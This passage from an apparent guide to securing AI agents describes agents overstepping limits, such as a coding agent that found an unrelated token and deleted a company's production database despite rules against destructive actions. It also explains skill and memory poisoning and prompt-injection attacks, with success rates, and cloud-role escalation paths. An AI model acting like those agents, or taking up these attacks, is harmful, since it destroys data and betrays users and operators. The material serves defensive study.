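These remedies are easier to apply when preferences and rules are in different files. The Claude Code handbook separates instructions about behavior, reference files the agent consults when needed, and short notes the agent writes for itself. It recommends keeping stable facts about a project in reviewed files under version control. With separate files, the finance team could lock its payment rules and still let the assistant record that a supplier prefers PDF invoices.

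Gadgil and colleagues propose that low-trust files should be able to supply facts but not override safety rules or general instructions. A label alone won't achieve this, because once text is in the context window, how much authority it has depends on the model. In their own tests, the rule about the outdated package was in a preferences file that the software didn't load automatically, yet three of the four models followed it in 80% to 100% of single sessions.

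Software can enforce the separation more strictly if the finance team's list of things the assistant may save becomes a form for each supplier, with fields for an invoice format (such as PDF), a language and a contact name. The form has no field for a new procedure for confirming bank details. The assistant also can't remember a useful preference that nobody thought to put on the form, so a clerk who wants one saved has to ask the finance team to add a field.

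## Skills that agents write for themselves

A form with fixed fields keeps new procedures out of the accounts-payable assistant's memory, but some agents, such as HERMES, deliberately save procedures as *skills*. A skill can be text or code, and the agent loads and follows it when it matches the task. People also write many skills.

### From a finished task to a skill

Suppose the assistant reconciles a supplier's monthly statement for the first time. It matches each line to an invoice, works out that the supplier rounds tax differently, and emails a list of discrepancies to the clerk. The software keeps a *trace* of the session, which records every message, tool call and result. A language model reads the trace and extracts the steps that look reusable, and the software stores them as a skill, with a name and a description of when to use it. When a clerk asks for another reconciliation,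 the software matches the request to that description and loads the skill. If the assistant has to correct a step, it may revise the stored version.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, a study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, write the extraction as

s = π_T(π_L(e))

Here e is a record of past experience. π_L loads it, and π_T transforms it into a skill s, which consists of a name, a description and code. π_P stores the skill in a library S, and a router, π_R(q, S), selects skills for a new request q. None of these functions has to distinguish a step the clerk requested from one that came from instructions in a supplier's email.

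### Why a skill is riskier than a stored fact

A skill tells the agent what to do, such as "after reconciling, send a copy of the statement to the archive address", whereas a false account number in memory does harm only if the model uses it. If the skill is code, the software can run it without the model reviewing each line again. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that tools an agent writes for itself have no outside audit trail. They also argue that a dangerous tool tends to stay in the library once it proves useful.

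Revising a skill can make this worse, because the agent often has only weak evidence about whether a run went well. A skill that reconciles the statement correctly but also sends a copy to a stranger will finish without an error every month. The agent will count the run as a success because it saw no error and the clerk thanked it.

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes how an outsider could exploit this. A support agent reads a troubleshooting page with hidden instructions and saves part of the hidden text in a note on what worked. As in Unit 42's attack, the saved text later makes the agent leak data, here from a different user's ticket.

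That scenario is hypothetical, but Yang, He and colleagues also tested web agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The attack succeeded in about 77% of later tasks when the agent kept raw history, about 12% when it kept written reflections, and 3% to 15% when it kept refined lessons. In agents that kept only recent history, the hostile text included an instruction to revisit the attacker's page before every action. This added a new copy of the text before the old one dropped out, so the text stayed in the context window for all 20 later tasks.

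Turning history into lessons clearly filtered out much of the attack. But the hostile text in these tests was conspicuous, with repeated demands marked as most important, so a summarizer was likely to drop it. The agents with searchable memory also went through 300 baited tasks before the test, far more exposure than a single visit to a malicious page.

### Do harmful steps survive extraction?

SkillJack tested less conspicuous text. Ying and colleagues wrote 65 traces that presented a harmful action as innocent, such as sending data outside the company as a "backup". They paired these with 65 traces that described similar actions in openly malicious language, and added 20 clean ones. The harmful actions were data theft, gaining extra privileges, unauthorized transfers and installing a backdoor.

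SkillX and Anything2Skill, two systems that extract skills, processed the traces using DeepSeek-v4-flash. The same model also labeled traces and skills as malicious or benign.

| System | Disguised traces that produced a skill | Openly malicious traces that produced a skill | Disguised traces flagged by the judge | Resulting skills flagged by the judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SkillX | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 11.4% |
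| Anything2Skill, reading the whole trace | 41.5% | 0% | 100% | 44.4% |
| Anything2Skill, using only the user's messages | 10.8% | 1.5% | 100% | 28.6% |

Extraction therefore made the attack much harder to detect, though the drop in detection for SkillX probably overstates the effect. SkillX split the 65 disguised traces into 264 skills, about four per trace, and some of those may have contained nothing harmful for the judge to find. Anything2Skill wrote about one skill per trace when it read the whole trace, so its drop from 100% to 44.4% is a better measure of the effect.

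The judge's verdicts also depended heavily on how skills were labeled. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, it flagged 36.7% when given only the content and 10.0% when also given the reassuring name and documentation. A reviewer should probably read a skill's steps before its description.

Ying and colleagues then gave the SkillX router 32 tasks related to the attacks and 15 unrelated ones. The router selected a harmful skill for 56.2% of the related tasks and 20.0% of the unrelated ones. For Anything2Skill, the rate on related tasks was 89.2%. These figures measure only selection, because the agents didn't carry out the actions. The libraries were also unrealistic, with 305 poisoned skills and only 51 clean ones for SkillX. However, the figures leave out any harmful skill that both the judge and the pattern detector missed.

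To test cleanup, the researchers deleted the original traces and repeated 25 of the tasks. Harmful skills came up in 40% of the tasks before the deletion and 32% after it. The difference is only two tasks and may just be variation in the router's choices, since the skill library is separate from the traces and deleting them doesn't change it.

### Attacks through conversation

SkillJack's attacker gets a record into the material an agent learns from. In *EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a user who talks to the agent. Each attack is a short exchange in which the attacker asks for something harmful, writes the harmful reply that appears in the record, praises that reply, and asks the agent to save it as a skill.

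The attack has three stages. In *generation*, the attacker tries to get a harmful skill into the library. In *escalation*, the attacker calls the stored skill outdated and asks the agent to overwrite it with a more harmful version. In *reinforcement*, the attacker asks a question that should make the agent retrieve the skill, praises the answer, and tells the agent to treat it as the standard from then on.

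The main tests ran AutoSkill, an agent that writes and revises its own skills, on GPT-4o-mini. An attack succeeded if the agent stored the harmful capability within four attempts. A judge checked this by asking related questions in a new session.

| Stages the attacker used | Generation | Escalation | Reinforcement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generation only | 51.6% | not applicable | not applicable |
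| Generation and escalation | 52.0% | 57.5% | not applicable |
| All three | 43.5% | 54.6% | 49.9% |

The headline figures of 43.5%, 54.6% and 49.9% all come from the last row. Escalation can succeed more often than generation because an escalation or reinforcement conversation can create a new harmful skill even if generation failed. The 54.6% is therefore not the share of stored skills that got worse.

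The stored skills also affected later answers. On harmless-sounding questions that resembled those skills, AutoSkill gave harmful answers 19.2% of the time after the full attack, compared with 6.5% without it. The rate rose from 5.5% to 32.5% for Voyager, an agent that stores skills as code, and from 8.8% to 15.2% for ExpeL, which stores lessons from past tasks. ExpeL's refusals also rose from 16.2% to 51.0%, so poisoned skills can make an agent less useful as well as less safe.

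Like MINJA, this attack would matter most where users share what the agent has saved. Kim and colleagues found that an ordinary jailbreak worked more often (33.6%) for a user who only wants a harmful answer. But if every supplier could chat with the accounts-payable assistant, one could teach it a procedure that it later used with the others.

### Skills stored as code

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi et al., 2026) studies coding agents that save their skills as programs. For each task, the agent retrieves the five most similar skills, reads their source code as examples, and writes a new skill. The attacker publishes a few hostile skills to the library. The attack works even if the agent never runs them, because the agent copies the hostile code into its own skill, as a programmer might copy a standard block from a neighboring file, and then runs the copy.

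The researchers put eight hostile skills in a library with 232 harmless ones. Each hostile skill looked like a normal helper but contained harmful code in a block labeled as required infrastructure. Across six models and 153 programming tasks, agents stored a new skill that reproduced the block in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. In nearly every case, the harmful code also ran and contacted the researchers' test server. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks when the label was removed.

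The attacker can raise this rate by rewriting the descriptions to match one kind of task. With this change, it reached 86.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next on 15 testing tasks. However, the rate was 46.7% even without the hostile parts, so roughly half of the 86.7% reflects how often the model copies ordinary code.

Copies can keep spreading after someone removes the originals. Wu and colleagues model this in the same way as an epidemic:

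ρ = c · q · φ

Each infected skill produces an average of ρ new infected skills per round. This number depends on how often later tasks retrieve the infected skill (q), the chance that the agent copies a skill it has retrieved (c), and the share of new skills that stay in the library (φ). The infection can grow if ρ is above 1 and dies out if ρ is below 1.

In the test, the researchers removed the eight originals after the first round and replaced half of the remaining library each round. By round five, Qwen3-Coder-Next was copying hostile code in 68% of tasks. Two other models also stayed infected, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 quickly returned to normal. DeepSeek copied more readily than most models, but it wrote skills for such specific tasks that later searches rarely returned them. The formula wrongly predicted that the infection would persist in DeepSeek, so it is more useful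 for explaining infections than for predicting them.

The setup encouraged copying, because the researchers asked for a reusable tool on every task and presented stored skills only as code to read. They had also selected tasks suited to tool writing, and DeepSeek's rate was 25.8% on the full set of 500 tasks, compared with 41.8% on the selected ones. Real libraries may also contain a smaller share of hostile skills. Wu and colleagues cite an audit that found 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380 in online marketplaces. But with only one hostile skill among the 232 harmless ones, DeepSeek still copied it in 19.6% of tasks.

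Scanners did poorly on the copies. A blocklist containing the names of all the planted skills caught none of 275 copies, because the agent had chosen new names. A code scanner caught 85%, but only 7% after the attacker changed one line. A prompt-injection classifier flagged all eight originals but only 11% of the copies, and it also flagged 47% of the harmless library. Lin, Deng and colleagues report a similar weakness in HERMES, where the built-in scanner blocked 1 of 40 attacks that came through the agent's own learning process.

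### When nobody poisons the skills

All of these attacks tamper with what the agent learns from. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ordinary learning can also weaken an agent. In the learning phase, a simulated user asks OpenClaw to read a document or message and complete the task described in it, then thanks the agent when it does. In the test phase, an attacker who had no influence on the learning phase adds a similar task to a new document, but the user asks only for a report or summary.

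The study used two learning methods. MetaClaw has a language model review each session and write at most three skills, which it can add to the system prompt in later sessions. OpenClaw-RL uses the feedback to adjust the model's weights through reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the agent carried out the outsider's task before and after learning, averaged over five kinds of task.

| Model | Learned skills | Reinforcement learning |
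|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% → 53.5% | 7.2% → 46.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0% → 38.5% | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% → 19.2% | 1.2% → 18.5% |
| Inkling-Small | 2.2% → 16.2% | 3.0% → 6.0% |

The skills came from only 12 conversations per task. Results also varied a lot around the averages. The rate rose in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task with learned skills, and in 8 of 15 with reinforcement learning.

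Wang, Liu and colleagues call the proposed cause *authorization conflation*. The user's thanks reward the agent for carrying out the task, but the agent doesn't learn that the task was legitimate only because the user had asked for it. The accounts-payable assistant could learn to act on supplier emails in the same way if a clerk often writes "read this email and take care of what the supplier wants". Later, when the clerk asks only for a summary, the assistant might act on the email as well.

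Controlled tests provide good evidence for this explanation, although they cover only one model and one kind of task. With Qwen3.8-27B on a file-creation task, praise for completing embedded tasks raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 35.8%. When the user criticized the agent for the same actions, the rate stayed at 0%. Mixing in 12 conversations about documents that contained no tasks barely lowered the rate, to 35.0%. When the documents in those conversations contained tasks and the user praised the agent for leaving them alone, the rate fell to 5.8%.

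Of 17 skills that GPT-OSS-120B received for one task, seven told the agent to carry out instructions found in files, eight more did so in their examples, and none required the user's permission. The same skill-writing model also produced a library that told Qwen3.8-27B to check with the user first, and with that library the attack failed on all 40 documents. So a team can't assume that the same learning process will always produce equally safe skills.

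Putting markers around tool results and telling the agent to act on them only with the user's authorization still left the agent with learned skills vulnerable. The attack's success rate fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, compared with 0% before learning. The experiments were short and used simulated services, and every conversation in the main learning phase taught the same habit. Months of varied use might have a weaker effect or reinforce the habit further.

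### What learned skills are worth

The benefits of skills depend a great deal on how the agent gets them. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that curated skills raised performance by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points over having no skills, while skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, gives a smaller average loss of 1.3 points for self-written skills.

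However, the agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no completed run to learn from. Other systems have done better. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that self-written skills raised its agent's average score from 74.9% to 85.2% on the tasks they covered, compared with 81.2% for human-written skills. On one task, though, the score fell from 80% to 20%.

*Learning by Doing* (2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, which builds skills only from runs that a verifier has confirmed. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, these skills raised a small model's success by 32.6 points. They added little when the agent already knew how to do the task. Merging two similar procedures with opposite rules could also preserve the wrong rule.

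Learned skills therefore seem most worthwhile for unfamiliar tasks that recur often and produce results that software can check. The monthly reconciliation is one such task. A skill for handling unusual requests from suppliers would be harder to verify and would give outsiders more influence.

### Tests that check effects

A test that only checks whether the agent finished its task can make a dangerous skill look like an improvement. In one test by Wang, Liu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B had to send a coworker a summary of an email. Learned skills raised its success rate from 44.2% to 97.5%, but the agent also added someone to a chat channel without permission in 62.5% of conversations.

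*SoK* recommends automatic tests that compare the state of the environment with the expected outcome. For the reconciliation skill, a team could use a copy of the payments system and check that the agent sent the right list to the clerk, changed no other records and sent no other messages. Some test documents should also contain instructions that the user hasn't asked the agent to follow. These tests would catch many unwanted actions, but they could miss a harmful step that runs only for a particular supplier.

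### Narrow scope

A skill for reconciling one supplier's statements can do less damage than one for "processing financial documents", because fewer tasks will load it. The EVOMAL results support this, since infections lasted in models whose general-purpose skills kept matching unrelated tasks. The software can enforce a narrow scope by attaching a supplier and task type to each skill and checking both before loading it. However, the assistant then has to learn some procedures more than once.

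### Review and signatures

Wu and colleagues propose a quarantine for newly written skills. A curator reviews and signs each one before it enters the usable library, and the agent can't forge the signature. This stops copies from spreading through the agent's own skills, provided the curator doesn't approve an infected one. It doesn't stop harm from a hostile skill that was already in the library, and it takes as much staff time and causes as much delay as a quarantine for memories.

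A simpler option is to tell the agent in its system prompt not to copy blocks labeled as required. This reduced copying in EVOMAL's main tests to at most 1.8%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. It probably wouldn't help against SkillJack's disguised steps, which come from the agent's own history and have no such label.

Automatic review also has limits. Ying and colleagues had a model screen SkillX skills before storage, which reduced harmful selections to 1 in 15 tasks. But the success measure relied on the same kind of judge, so some of the improvement was almost guaranteed. A monitor that blocked known risky actions reduced harmful selections to zero, but there were two when it was combined with the screening. The screening had removed some skills, so the router chose others whose actions the monitor didn't recognize. Teams should therefore test their defenses together.

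### Deletion that follows the source

The search for everything an agent saved after reading a hostile email has to include its skills. Ying and colleagues recommend linking each skill to the records it came from, so that removing a record triggers a review of the skill. EVOMAL shows that the links must also cover any other skills the agent read while writing it, because hostile code can pass from skill to skill without appearing in the original task.

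Such a search can turn up a lot of useful material, just as deleting a few conversation turns in LinEra erased most of the memories derived from long sessions. Suspending the affected skills during the review is safer than leaving them active and less wasteful than deleting them all. With version control, the team can restore an earlier version of the reconciliation skill and then reapply only the later revisions that came from trusted runs.

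## Giving agents broad cloud roles

A reconciliation skill that secretly sends statements to a stranger works only if the agent has permission to read the statements and a way to send them. A poisoned memory or a bad line in an instruction file also depends on the agent's access. Hostile text can change what an agent attempts, but the agent's *execution role*, the cloud identity it runs under, determines what it can do in the company's cloud systems. Teams often give this role far more access than the job requires, so one hijacked agent can put the whole cloud account at risk.

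### Who can do what to which resource

A company's cloud account contains its stored files, databases and running programs. Every request to the account comes from an *identity*, which may belong to a person or a program, and specifies an *action* to perform on a *resource*. When the accounts-payable assistant opens an invoice, the identity is the assistant's execution role, the action is reading a file, and the resource is the invoice file, which is stored in a *bucket* (a named storage area).

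AWS gives users and roles no permissions by default. An administrator grants permissions through *policies*, documents that list which actions an identity can perform, on which resources and under what conditions.

A policy can use an asterisk as a *wildcard*, which matches anything. `repository/invoice-agent` names one repository of program images, while `repository/*` covers all of them. The action `s3:*` allows every operation on S3, AWS's file storage service, including deletion. The platform enforces a policy regardless of what text the model receives.

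A program proves its identity with a credential. A long-lived key works until someone revokes it, so a copy forgotten in a file can stay dangerous for years. Cloud platforms can instead issue temporary credentials that expire after minutes or hours. A program often gets these from the *metadata service*, an internal address that code on the same machine can query. Developers then don't have to store a key, but hostile code on the machine can request the credential too.

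### The confused deputy

Suppose a supplier sends an email that gets the assistant to open a competitor's invoices. The storage service allows the request because the assistant has permission to read the invoices. The supplier has no cloud identity, and nothing in the request shows that the email prompted it. The assistant is a confused deputy because it uses its own authority to make a request that someone else shaped.

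This mistake can also happen in an ordinary web application, since it too serves many people under one identity. But its programmers know which requests it can make and can write a check for each one. An agent's model composes its requests while it runs, partly from text written by outsiders, so its developers can't write a check for each request in advance.

Let R be the operations the role permits, U the operations that the person behind the request may perform, and T the operations that the current task needs. A careful system would allow only

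R ∩ U ∩ T

But if the cloud platform receives only the role's credential, it will allow anything in R. For the supplier, U might include only checking the status of his own invoices.

The agent's tools also limit what it can do. An agent whose only tool reads invoices can't delete a bucket, even if its role permits deletion. This protection mostly disappears once the agent can run code or shell commands, because code can send any request the role allows.

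### A wildcard policy and a scoped one

Suppose the manufacturer's AWS account contains five agents, including the accounts-payable assistant. Each has its own memory store and code interpreter, an isolated environment where it can run code it has written. The account also has 20 storage buckets and 30 repositories of container images, which are packaged programs ready to run. A team in a hurry might give the assistant a wildcard for each type of resource instead of a scoped policy that names the few resources it uses.

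| In the account | Within reach under the wildcard policy | Within reach under the scoped policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 storage buckets | 20, to read, change or delete | 1, to read |
| 30 image repositories | 30 | 1 |
| 5 agent memory stores | 5 | 1 |
| 5 code interpreters | 5 | 0 |
| 4 other agents | 4 | 0 |
| **64 resources** | **64** | **3** |

The difference between a broad role and a narrow one can be very small in the policy text. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, a guide for developers who deploy agents, shows a role that can download images from `repository/*`. For production, the guide recommends replacing the asterisk with the name of one agent's repository.

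Scoping the role protects the other 61 resources, which have nothing to do with paying suppliers, but it doesn't make the assistant safe. An attacker who hijacks the assistant can still leak every invoice in the one bucket and poison the assistant's memory. The fake invoice from the earlier example also still works if the assistant has permission to change suppliers' bank details. The payments database has its own permissions, which determine what a query can change.

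### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is the part of Amazon Bedrock that hosts agents. Its starter toolkit, a command-line tool from AWS, could automatically create an agent's runtime, memory store, image repository and execution role. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that the automatically created role's permissions covered every AgentCore agent in the same account.

To exploit this, an attacker must first control an agent that runs under the default role and be able to send cloud requests from it. The account must also contain other agents or images worth attacking. Unit 42 assumes the first compromise has already happened, so its report describes how far an attack can spread and doesn't estimate how often one begins.

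The role had wildcards for four kinds of resource. It could read and write any agent's memory, but an attacker needed the memory store's ID, which is hard to guess. Because the role also had a wildcard for container images, Unit 42 could use one agent's role to download another agent's image, and it found the memory ID in a settings file inside. With the ID, an attacker could read the other agent's conversations or plant false memories. The image could also contain source code and other sensitive files.

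The role could also run code in any code interpreter in the account. Interpreters have their own roles, so an attacker who hijacked the agent could gain extra permissions by finding an interpreter with a broader role. The last wildcard allowed the agent to invoke any other agent, including one with access to more sensitive systems.

In *AgentCore or AgentSore* (2026), Kennedy Torkura reproduced all four attack paths in an AWS account. His company, Mitigant, sells attack simulations. He created two agents, gave one the wildcard role, and used it to attack the other. The attack itself took less than a minute. Since he attached the role himself, the test confirms what the role permits but not how many companies use it in production.

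Torkura also found that a company might not notice such an attack. By default, AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, doesn't record when an agent reads or writes memory, starts an interpreter session or invokes another agent, so a team has to turn on extra logging. Even then, the log hides the text of a new memory, so the team can confirm that one agent wrote to another's memory but not what it wrote.

Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are "designed for development and testing purposes". It also told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". The advice is clear, but it helps only teams that read it, and the toolkit appealed to teams mainly because they did not have to think about roles.

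AWS now recommends a newer tool for new projects. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* has a sample execution role that doesn't grant access to other agents' memory, interpreters or runtimes. But it still uses `repository/*` for container images, so a team that copies it unchanged would let each agent download all the other agents' images in that region.

### Google Vertex AI Agent Engine

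Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine, another hosting service, also gave agents broad permissions by default. Agents ran under a Google-managed account called a *service agent*, which is not itself an AI agent. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described how code inside a deployed agent could take this account's credentials and use them across the customer's project (a group of cloud resources).

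The attacker needs to run code inside an agent. Unit 42 did this by deploying its own malicious agent, with a tool that requested the credentials from the metadata service and returned them. A real attacker might publish a useful-looking agent and wait for a company to deploy it. This attack doesn't require prompt injection, because the malicious code is part of the agent's program.

Four storage permissions caused the problem: `storage.buckets.get`, `storage.buckets.list`, `storage.objects.get` and `storage.objects.list`. Together, they let the service agent find every bucket in the project and read every file, but not change or delete files. An accounts-payable assistant hosted this way could expose payroll files and contracts if the company kept them in the same project.

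The credentials also gave access to some of Google's own systems. Unit 42 downloaded private container images that form the core of the hosting service and found internal deployment files. But it couldn't access a restricted bucket named in those files, and Google confirmed that the service agent can't alter the production images.

Unit 42 was also concerned about the credential's *OAuth scopes*, which separately limit the Google services a token can contact. The scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers couldn't edit them. But the service agent had no permission by default to read data in those services, so the scopes alone didn't expose anyone's email.

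Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers run the agent under their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs. Google has changed the deployment process since the research, and Unit 42 says its original code may no longer work. That doesn't show the default permissions are narrower, so customers still need to check them.

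### From a low-privilege user to the agent's role

An attacker inside the company may not need a malicious prebuilt agent. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber found that a user with permission to update an agent in Agent Engine could also gain the service agent's permissions.

The user adds malicious code to one of the agent's tools and uploads the new version. In the researchers' test, the tool was a currency converter. The next time anyone triggers the tool, the code runs and collects the service agent's token from the metadata service. With this token, the user can read all chat sessions, the agent's memories and the project's storage buckets. The user didn't need storage permissions to upload the code, because Agent Engine accepted it from a public bucket in any account.

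Shparaga and Hasson call this a confused deputy attack because the user ends up with privileges that updating an agent doesn't require. The deputy is Google's hosting service, which runs the user's code under a more powerful identity, and the language model plays almost no part in the attack.

Their other finding requires even less access. It concerns Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads computing work across a cluster of machines. A user with the read-only "Viewer" role could open a link in Google's console and get full control of the cluster's main machine. From there, the user could take a token that could read and write storage buckets and databases in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The token's scopes did not allow it to change permissions.

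Google told the researchers that both services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team. Its position is defensible for Agent Engine, since anyone who can change a program can usually do what the program can do. It is much harder to defend for Ray, because an administrator who assigns a role called "Viewer" wouldn't expect it to include control of a machine. For both services, a company that reviews only the agent's role will miss the people who can take over the agent.

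### Damage without an attacker

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

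The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for a credential that would allow this and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. A single nine-second request removed the production database and made its backups unavailable.

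The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup from three months earlier and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company later recovered all the data. Crane says that every Railway token had complete access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that a token created for managing domains could delete a production database.

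Crane had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions. After the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model can write a plausible explanation without any reliable record of the cause. But the deletion shows that the rules didn't stop a request that the token allowed.

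Narrowing the agent's execution role wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent used a credential it found on the machine. An agent's real authority includes every key it can read. A carefully scoped role would do little to limit the accounts-payable assistant if the assistant could search a file containing the clerk's administrator password.

Amazon had a smaller incident in December 2025, though the cause is disputed. According to a Financial Times report summarized by Reuters, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate an environment. This reportedly caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers. Amazon says the interruption affected one cost-management service in one region and resulted from "a misconfigured role", not from AI. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can choose a bad action and a role can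 wrongly permit it. A company can fix the role with more confidence than it can fix the agent's choices.

### When nobody knows the tasks in advance

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions it needs. It works well for a program that sends the same report every night, but an agent's needs can change with each request. An accounts-payable assistant may need only the invoice files for months, until a clerk asks it to compare an invoice with a contract in another bucket. The assistant can't fulfill this reasonable request if its role excludes contracts, but a role that includes every bucket anyone might ask about is broad again.

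AWS has a similar difficulty with ordinary code. On August 12, AWS (2026) announced role manager, a feature that creates roles automatically and is on by default in some new accounts. For a defined task, such as sending an event to a queue, AWS knows which permissions are necessary and grants only those. When a customer runs their own code as a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand), AWS can't know what the code will call. It therefore attaches the PowerUserAccess policy, which gives the function broad access to AWS services but doesn't let it manage identities or account settings.

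AWS recommends narrowing these roles and turning off role manager before a system goes into production. This is reasonable for a Lambda function, because its code is fixed and the team can eventually find most of the permissions it needs in its logs. An agent may need different permissions whenever someone asks a new question, so the team can never be sure its list of permissions is complete.

Broad roles also cause no visible problems on most days, while narrow roles produce errors and complaints, so a team under pressure has a reason to postpone narrowing its agents' permissions.

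### A separate identity for each agent

The first step is to give each agent its own identity, since a shared role needs the combined permissions of all the agents that use it. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes such an identity. By default, it lets the agent use the model and access its own logs, sessions, memories and sandboxes. The developer has to grant any other permissions.

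Google also binds the identity's tokens to the environment where the agent runs and rejects them from anywhere else. This should stop an attacker from using a copied token on another machine, although hostile code inside the agent can still use the token. When the agent acts for a user, the logs show both the agent's and the user's identities, so an investigator can see whose session led to a request.

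A developer has to choose this option when creating the agent. Google also lets administrators grant a role to every agent in a project or organization. This is convenient for logging, but using it for data access would recreate the original problem. Google Cloud recommends granting access to sensitive data agent by agent.

### Permissions based on observed use

A team that can't predict which permissions an agent needs can observe it for a while. AWS recommends starting a role with no permissions and adding only what each task requires. For an existing role, IAM Access Analyzer reads the CloudTrail logs and drafts a policy covering the actions the agent has used. AWS advises repeating this review every quarter.

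The draft policy reflects only what the assistant did while the team was observing it. If the team observes the accounts-payable assistant in May, the draft may leave out permissions it needs for a report at the end of June. If an attacker hijacks the assistant during May and makes it read payroll files, the draft may allow access to those files. Someone who understands the assistant's job has to read the draft before the team applies it.

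The logs also have to be complete. Torkura found that CloudTrail leaves out many of AgentCore's operations unless a team turns on extra logging, so a policy drafted from default logs could miss permissions the agent needs. The agent would then fail with an access error, which a hurried team might fix by adding a wildcard.

### A ceiling on permissions

A *permission boundary* is a maximum that an administrator sets for a role. The role can perform an action only if both its policy and its boundary allow it:

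effective permissions = policy ∩ boundary

The boundary grants no permissions by itself. It helps when the policy is wrong, for example because a developer added a wildcard to get past an error. It also stops an agent that can edit policies from raising its own permissions, as long as the agent can't change or remove the boundary.

A permission ceiling helps with unpredictable tasks, because it is often easier to list what an agent should never do than everything it might need. The finance team may not know which reports the assistant will use next year, but it knows that the assistant should never delete a database or open payroll files. AWS and Google can both apply such limits across an organization. But a list of forbidden actions leaves out any danger that nobody thought of, so a ceiling should supplement a narrow policy, not replace it.

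### Credentials for one task and one user

A role's policy has to cover everything the agent does, but a single task usually needs much less. When a clerk asks about one supplier, the agent software can request a temporary credential with a *session policy*, which restricts the role's permissions for that session. The credential might let the agent read only that supplier's folder. AWS recommends that such credentials last 15 to 60 minutes.

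Ordinary software should choose the session policy before the model reads any outside text. If the model chose it, instructions in a supplier's email could lead it to pick a broader one. The software can take the supplier's name from the clerk's selection on a screen. This works well for routine questions but poorly for open-ended ones such as "find out why costs rose in March".

The credential should also reflect who is asking. In AWS's design, the agent passes on a token that identifies the user, and the system holding the data checks what that user may see. A junior clerk then can't use the agent to read executives' expenses. This addresses the confused deputy problem most directly, because it adds the user's permissions (U in the expression above) to the decision. But each connected system has to support these checks, and the user's identity has to be genuine.

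One AgentCore operation issues a token for any user ID the agent software supplies, without verifying the ID. A hijacked agent with permission to call this operation might be able to supply the ID of a user with broader access. AWS tells production teams to block the operation when they can use verified tokens, although AWS's sample execution role allows it.

When the assistant processes a supplier's email overnight, there may be no clerk involved. The safest choice is then to treat the supplier as the requester and allow access only to that supplier's records. If a clerk asks the assistant to summarize the same email, the session has the clerk's permissions, and instructions in the email could cause the assistant to misuse them. Limiting the session to the current task still helps.

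Short lifetimes mainly reduce the danger of stolen or forgotten credentials. They do little to stop a harmful action during the session. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a 15-minute token would have allowed it.

### Approval for actions that can't be undone

Some tasks require dangerous permissions. A team can keep these out of the agent's normal role and grant them for a single operation after a person approves it, then have the access expire automatically. Crane argues that approval must require a step the agent can't complete itself, such as a confirmation by text message.

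Approval works only if the person can tell what the agent's action will do. Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes an incident in February 2026 in which he watched Claude Code destroy the systems behind his online courses. He was using Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources according to a file that records what it manages. The agent was supposed to remove some duplicates, but it proposed deleting everything Terraform had created. This seemed sensible to Grigorev, so he didn't stop it.

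Grigorev hadn't noticed that the agent had replaced the current record with an older one that listed the production systems. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its snapshots. AWS found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. An approval screen that listed the production database by name would probably have prevented the deletion, while one that showed only the command might not have.

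Grigorev now reviews each plan and runs destructive commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. In an interview with Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he discusses why limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. Several commands can often produce the same result, so an agent can easily get around a blocklist by accident.

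A delay can protect a company even when the approval fails. Railway already held volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours before erasing them, and after the PocketOS incident it extended this delay to deletions requested by programs. The finance team could similarly delay changes to suppliers' bank details. The assistant would record the requested change, and the payments system would keep using the old account for two days while a clerk called the supplier on a number the company already had.

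## Passing model output to other software unchecked

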